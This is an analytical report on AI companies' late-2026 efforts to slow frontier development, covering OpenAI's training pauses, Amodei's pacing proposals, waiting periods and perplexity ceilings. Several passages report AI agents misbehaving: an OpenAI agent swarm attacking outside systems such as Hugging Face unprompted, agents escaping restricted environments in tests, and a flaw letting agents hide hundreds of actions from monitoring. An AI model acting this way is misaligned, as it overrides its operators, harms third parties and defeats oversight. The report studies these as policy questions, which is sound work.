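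This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Altman presented it as keeping a promise, writing in a post that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI had less choice about slowing down Astra. Forlini reported that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Still, OpenAI acted early, on only preliminary evidence that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about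 its plans to delay the release.

Still, some Astra training continued under the stricter rules, and OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after imposing them. People could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had paused the model's development.

OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for stopping individual runs. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is more precise than anything company leaders had said about slowing down. It specifies a trigger, an action and who decides, makes pausing the default, and doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it applies to one run at a time, and outsiders can't see whether the teams follow it.

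Anthropic, like OpenAI, stopped some work. In mid-August it had argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, but by early September it had disclosed that it had temporarily stopped some of its training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

When OpenAI paused again in late September, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

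That was a sensible test, but OpenAI designed it and judged the result. It reported the resumption on October 23, three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published the results of a pilot review earlier in the year that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that they had not verified this.

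### Where the computing power went

OpenAI also published data on how it allocated computing power after it restricted Astra on August 7. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the drop.

These percentages imply that of every 100 chips used for this work before the restriction, about 25 were used for Astra-class models and 75 for others. Afterwards, about 10 were used for Astra-class models and 87 for others. The restriction therefore cut work on Astra-class models by more than half but reduced the total by only two or three percent.

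How much this slowed OpenAI depends on how useful the other work was for building future frontier models. Research slowed by about 2 percent if that work was as useful as work on Astra, by about 14 percent if each chip was half as useful on another model, and by 59 percent if the other work was useless for this purpose.

The data cover one week of RL work at a single company. Some teams may still have been recovering from the July shutdown, which would explain part of the rise in other work. In the weeks before the restriction, most Astra-class experiments had tested the new safety and security measures, so part of the decline was in safety work. But staff told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the computing power, which makes sense because chips are too expensive to leave idle.

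Restricting one model at a time can still be worthwhile. If Astra is unusually good at hacking, moving work to weaker models makes an escape less dangerous. The restriction does much less to give safety researchers more time, because staff can keep developing better training methods on the other models and apply them to Astra later.

To slow its capability research, a company would have to limit the total computing power used for it, or decide beforehand that any chips freed by a restriction would go to safety work. OpenAI acknowledged that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use such chips, but it did not propose a rule.

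## Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down, and the replies

Two days after OpenAI published Pachocki's essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) puts the post's views at 172 million.

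Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he had heard the same people express fear. If so, leaders' public statements may understate how worried they are. Outsiders can't check one employee's account of what colleagues told him, though he had worked at both companies.

Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought it wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon but would have much the same effect. Most earlier statements by company leaders had put the slowdown at some later stage, but Amodei called for one now, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their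 models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought developers should pursue using AI to build AI "very carefully, if at all". The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

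The first reason relies mostly on AI companies' reports about themselves, and OpenAI had cautioned six days earlier that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as much as its output of code and experiments. For the second, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People will be able to check this forecast by September 2027, but if no such attack happens, they won't know whether he was wrong or the companies had become more careful.

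### The three steps

As a first step, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other companies did.

In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

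The only step Anthropic took on alone, welcoming evaluators, does not slow anything down, because a company could do that and keep training at full speed. Evaluators could verify a slowdown once companies had agreed on one, which would answer Hassabis's 2023 question about who would do the monitoring.

The first step has also gone furthest. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. By then it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, a looser commitment than giving them employee-like access. In November Amodei proposed making such access a legal requirement, one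 of five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Amodei's best argument for evaluators is his admission in the essay that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders with access can find things a company has missed, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's internal system.

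Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, arguing that salaries matching those of Anthropic's engineers would come from people invested in Anthropic, and that evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He thought the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

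Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company, but that rule doesn't cover social ties.

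These objections are strong if the evaluators are supposed to restrain Anthropic, but weaker if they only have to tell the public what they find, because ending METR's access after a critical report would hurt Anthropic's reputation. Nolan (2026) calls the access "permanent" in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but without a law it lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

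There has been less progress on the second step. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body. That same month, chatbot subscribers sued AI companies over their leaders' calls to slow down. In October, a draft bill from Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the problem with pacing was that "no one knows what that means" or how to carry it out.

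On the third step, Trump and Xi agreed in late September to share information on AI dangers, though Trump ruled out slowing down.

### What an extra year or two would take

Unlike in 2023, Amodei thought companies now had a good use for extra time. He believed "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it to study current models and advance alignment.

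How much companies would have to slow down depends on how far off the critical level is. If it is *T* months away at the current pace, then gaining *E* extra months means working at

*T* / (*T* + *E*)

of that pace. Amodei may have had a more distant level in mind than the swarm that could take over the internet, but 6 to 12 months is the nearest thing to a date in his argument.

| Time left at the current pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
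|---|---|---|
| 6 months | One third | One fifth |
| 12 months | One half | One third |

These are big reductions. They fit his remark that progress "will still seem fast" only if research has sped up as much as he thinks. If research has doubled in speed since the spring, halving the current pace would return it to the spring's pace.

In a year, researchers could work through many known faults if they matched the speed of the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' August experiment. A year would probably not be enough for the AI "MRI scan", which Amodei had bet would be reliable in 2030 at the earliest. If the critical level is a year away from September 2026, two extra years would delay it to September 2029, still before 2030. But AI may have sped up the research since he made the bet.

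"Greatly reduce" is hard to test without an estimate of the initial risk. As a check, researchers could write down how they expect each new model to misbehave before it is trained, and the outside evaluators could compare those predictions with what they find. If the predictions improved from one model to the next, researchers would have gained some understanding during the slowdown. A year without incidents would be weaker evidence, because better security alone could explain it. Even good predictions might fail for the most important model, the first at the critical level.

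Amodei also wanted the extra time for public debate about how society uses AI. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, likewise thought that AI was moving too fast for most institutions, including governments. Public debate doesn't require a breakthrough in alignment, though an extra year is a short time for most legislatures.

### What changed about China, and what didn't

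In January Amodei had wanted to deny chips to authoritarian countries first and use the resulting lead to slow down later. In September he wanted American companies to start slowing down with the lead they already had, and his plan included coordination with China "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei still wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In January he had seen "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he again asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and he wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He also still doubted that a broad agreement with China was possible. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that in a CBS News interview Amodei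 conceded only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons.

Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Epoch AI had put that lead at seven months on average, so the companies could gain at most seven months by using up the whole lead, which is less than the year or two he wanted.

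A US slowdown might slow China too. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If American companies are 12 months from the critical level and Chinese companies are 19, taking an extra year would get the Americans there in 24 months. The Chinese would get there first unless their own pace dropped by about a fifth. If the Americans took two extra years, it would have to drop by almost half. A fifth seems possible, though nobody has measured the effect. Amodei also wanted to stop unauthorized distillation and theft. If he succeeded, Chinese developers would be slower to begin with, but an American slowdown would hold them back less.

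The ceiling matters less if a short Chinese lead would do little harm. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers. He also worried that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

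China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States sought technological hegemony in AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The policy observer Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed the essay to worries about competition. These replies came from the ministry and from researchers. No heads of Chinese AI companies were quoted, although an agreement would have to cover their companies' training runs.

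Xiang had a point about the tension. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The United States would then be bargaining with chip controls, and Amodei would have to be willing to give some of them up.

Others thought Amodei was already offering China too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had been posting that week about winning the AI race.

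### Who agreed and who promised

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same." The blogger Manton Reece quoted the reply in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman had also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for a few days.

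Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He did not say that xAI would slow down or let evaluators in. Berkowitz noted that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centers, so Musk had a business reason to be friendly, but he had been warning about AI long before the contract.

Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, also publicly agreed that day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the dissenter. Huang had spoken two days before the essay came out, so he was objecting to the general idea of slowing down. Nvidia sells the chips that companies train on and would probably lose sales if they trained less. Shultz wrote that Mark Zuckerberg was "trying to enter the fray" as well, but Shultz wasn't sure that Meta's models mattered enough. They would matter more if the leading companies slowed down and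 Meta didn't.

The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) referred to "new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, and others". Of the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, only Altman's included a definite commitment, and it was about access. Public agreement could still matter if each company was racing only because it expected the others to.

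When asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we could put guardrails". His answer was a serious setback for Amodei's second step, which needed government support for its legally difficult parts. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, had just asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models.

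The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Karpf believed Amodei's concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, who forecast and plan for advanced AI, thought Amodei was asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), they argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require a deal with China. They favored pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible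 without losing to China.

Like Tegmark, they disagree with Amodei mainly about how long it would take to make such systems safe. They don't think a year or two is enough to learn how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up safety research. Amodei continued to reject a pause in November, saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

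## November 2026: a training delay, a waiting period and a ceiling on capability

On November 30, eleven weeks after his first essay on pacing, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, he announced that Anthropic had delayed part of its own training, and he outlined a law that would slow every frontier developer. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability.

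### The law Amodei wants

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
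5. The government would pace the frontier by "blocking the training or deployment" of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

In June he had asked only for a government power to block a model's release, but the November plan also covers training and internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wanted federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. This position was more favorable to state law than the draft bill that had leaked from Anthropic in October.

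### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that it needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

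In the preceding months, dozens of Anthropic's technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, had switched indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reported that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research into making later ones more capable.

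Moving the staff is probably the hardest of these acts to fake, because more than 100 people would notice if it hadn't happened. The release pause slows development the least, because Anthropic can use an unreleased model internally after the 14 days.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. METR's evaluators may be better placed than a whistleblower to answer this, since people with employee-like access could look up when Anthropic had planned to start the run.

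Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, although investors may have been reacting to weekend rumors, unconfirmed by the company, that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption. A delay that doesn't hurt the share price is weaker evidence that the company sacrificed something, but other companies also have less reason to fear copying it.

### Fourteen days or ninety

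Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and he thinks no company should allow it.

A ban on using AI to build AI would also forbid the harmless end of that range. Amodei would instead restrict the newest models for a fixed time. He called the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

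If new generations of models come six months apart, a 14-day wait takes up about 8 percent of the interval, a 60-day wait a third, and a 90-day wait about half. If they came two months apart, a 14-day wait would take up almost a quarter of the interval and a 60-day wait nearly all of it. A fixed wait therefore works as a control rod should, restraining development more as the loop speeds up.

But research continues during the wait, because staff keep using the previous model. Suppose new models double the speed of research every six months. A company would then work about 20 percent more slowly if its best available model were 60 days old than it would with the newest one, and about 5 percent more slowly if that model were 14 days old. If those gaps persisted, a year's worth of research would take about three extra months with the 60-day-old model and about three extra weeks with the 14-day-old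 one.

The AI Futures Project's much more detailed model gives estimates of the same order. Lifland reported the first two columns of delays below, and Gould and Bostock calculated the third using the project's model.

| Waiting period | Until AI fully automates AI research | Until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
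| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because the handicap recurs with every generation of models. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small model improvement throughout the period of rapid progress.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he had hoped for in September. In their results, a 60-day wait gains about two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, because the gain per day was smaller for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the law could in principle require one that long. Anthropic's own waiting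 period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require.

The legal version would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with the version just before it.

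The waiting period could also give safety research a head start, a benefit that estimates of delay don't include. Anthropic's rule restricts research into capabilities, so for 14 days the company's safety researchers could use a better model than their colleagues who work on capabilities. Two weeks is short, though, and someone would have to decide which projects count as safety research.

### Six weeks of delay and two or three days of effect

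The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is too low, but not by much.

The estimate is only two to three days because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Researchers keep using existing models to look for better algorithms and training data, and the run can use whatever they find when it starts in January. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them had it been ready six weeks earlier. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, which is roughly the loss one would expect if the new model made research 5 to 7 percent faster.

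Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Amodei is measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead, while Lifland is measuring how much later the world would reach dangerous AI. Anthropic loses sales and perhaps its position when a model is late, even if everyone else gains hardly any extra time.

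Anthropic could answer that it wanted the time to make the weights hard to steal, which would make it harder for a rival to wipe out the American lead by copying the model. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven person-years of work. The estimate also covers only the training delay, not any slowdown from losing more than 100 people from the teams that build models.

These are good answers, and they suggest that the staff transfers matter more than the delay. But Amodei announced the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", so it is fair to ask how much it slows progress. By the project's figures, a 14-day wait maintained throughout the period of rapid progress would slow it several times as much as one six-week training delay.

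The project supports Amodei's first three principles and would make the waiting period longer. It objects mainly to the fifth, which would block a model unless safety has improved enough. Somebody would have to judge what is enough, and Lifland doubts that the current science of risk assessment can settle disputes about that. He would still prefer that the government, rather than the companies, make these judgments.

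The researchers would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators could check compliance without judging how safe a model is. The cap would also stop a company that restricts work on one model from moving the chips to others, as OpenAI largely did in August. Companies would also find better algorithms more slowly, because they could run fewer experiments.

### Too fast for some, self-serving to others

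Amodei defends Anthropic's presence at the frontier by describing a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, good candidates join the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing other companies into both. He thinks this would be worthwhile only if the practices at the "top" were good enough, and that they are still woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. In his view, Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small but hardly argues for it.

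Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's evaluators is some evidence that Amodei's method works, but admitting a few evaluators is a small sacrifice. Leaving the best model out of capability research for two weeks is a larger one, so a rival doing the same would be stronger evidence.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint, calling the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. The complaint has some merit, because a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can afford mandatory audits and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can.

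However, several of the plan's details would be strange choices for a company trying to escape or weaken regulation. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new rules. The waiting period would most affect whichever company has the strongest model, while a startup training its first model well behind the frontier would not have to wait.

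### OpenAI's ceiling

In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in a commentary of the same title.

In 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting how fast capability grows each year. A ceiling is stricter in that developers who reached it would have to stop until they met the condition for raising it, whereas under a yearly limit they could always build a somewhat better model the next year.

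Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI had never put the point so strongly, and they thought every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, the commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it applies only once somebody decides that a particular system would take control away from people, and OpenAI's leaders would be making that decision about their own product.

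The ceiling depends on others. OpenAI argued that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious companies from falling behind. It cited its September training pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost". Yet Altman had also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

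*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal had no start date, no figure for the first limit and no penalty, and named nobody to check compliance. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The ceiling would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

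He is right about the proposal as it stands, since no model that OpenAI might train next year would clearly break it. Landymore (2026) was harsher in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writing of Altman's worries, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." But OpenAI had gone further than in 2023 in one way, because it now had a scale in mind and had published its own scores on it.

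### What perplexity measures

The scale is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To compute perplexity, testers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the logarithms, average them, reverse the sign and apply the exponential function:

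perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can do this on real text, which is partly unpredictable.

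Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. OpenAI has measured this loss on internal code that it keeps out of training since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The log-perplexity figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are derived from them.

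| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Future models from which OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22. He argued that the various methods for building AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a computer can store a likely token in fewer bits than an unlikely one. In his view, people should judge how fast AI is advancing by how fast models improve at compressing text.

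He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Stanciuc's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. The loss of OpenAI's models had fallen steeply in 2026, and Pachocki thought another rapid series of advances in pretraining might come as soon as 2027.

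A limit on perplexity would fix one of the main problems with the compute limit OpenAI suggested in 2023, because better algorithms lower a model's perplexity and so count toward the limit. A METR employee, speaking personally, made a similar point in a reply that Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

Pachocki published the scores even though competitors can see from them where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage and called on Anthropic to publish its own scores.

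### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic did so on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss measures only what a model learned in pretraining. By Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, have the same loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it stronger, but it scores 137 to o3's 149, as the Japanese site oaoage reported in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The difference comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining.

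OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it would have held back GPT-4.5 and not much else at OpenAI until late 2025, by which time the company had gone from a chatbot to reasoning models.

A limit might still slow progress a good deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a strict limit would make a year's progress take about 23 months. That 11-month delay is more than twice what Gould and Bostock expect from a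 60-day waiting period, and about what Amodei hoped to gain.

Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer so neatly and treats it as an upper bound on a limit's effect. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put their money into RL, which would then advance faster than it has so far.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that this shift might itself be dangerous. Pachocki's September essay supports this point, since he warned there of what can go wrong when developers train a model hard on difficult goals. A perplexity limit would encourage companies to do more of such training. They would also need a limit on RL, but nobody has proposed an equally simple score for it. Pachocki did write "and other measurements", and he listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal.

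The third drawback is that companies can manipulate the number through what they train on or how they format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would be terrible at predicting words that contain a "z", and because the loss is logarithmic, confident mistakes raise it sharply. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave the right token a probability of one in a billion three times in every 400, its loss would rise to 0.91, the same as GPT-4's, although it would still be very good at most of its work.

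An evaluator who could see the model's individual predictions would probably spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a requirement to argue convincingly that a model is safe, because it at least involves a definite number. They think such a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing, and could be part of a larger set of rules.

Comparing companies is harder. Each one measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model treats the first two tokens in the earlier example as one and gives it a probability of 1/8, which is 1/2 times 1/4. Both models give the whole passage a probability of 1/64, but the second has a perplexity of 8 instead of 4. Testers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead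 of tokens, and an outside evaluator could run every company's model on the same secret text.

Kaplan would track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people are worried about than the ability to predict code, but they are harder to measure, as OpenAI found when it tried to judge how much its AI intern had sped up research.

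In an interview published on December 7, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point." If OpenAI expects transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, an obvious stopping point is 0.70. OpenAI could promise not to train a model below that loss until its monitoring meets a stated standard, and invite others to match that promise. The exact figure would be partly a guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, when OpenAI published its scores, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, so the next dangerous one could emerge above 0.70.

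## Leaders' statements in court, September to November 2026

A shared limit on perplexity would be an agreement among competitors about how good their products may become, and US antitrust law restricts such agreements. Pachocki proposed the limit after chatbot subscribers had already sued over much vaguer statements. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower AI development, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

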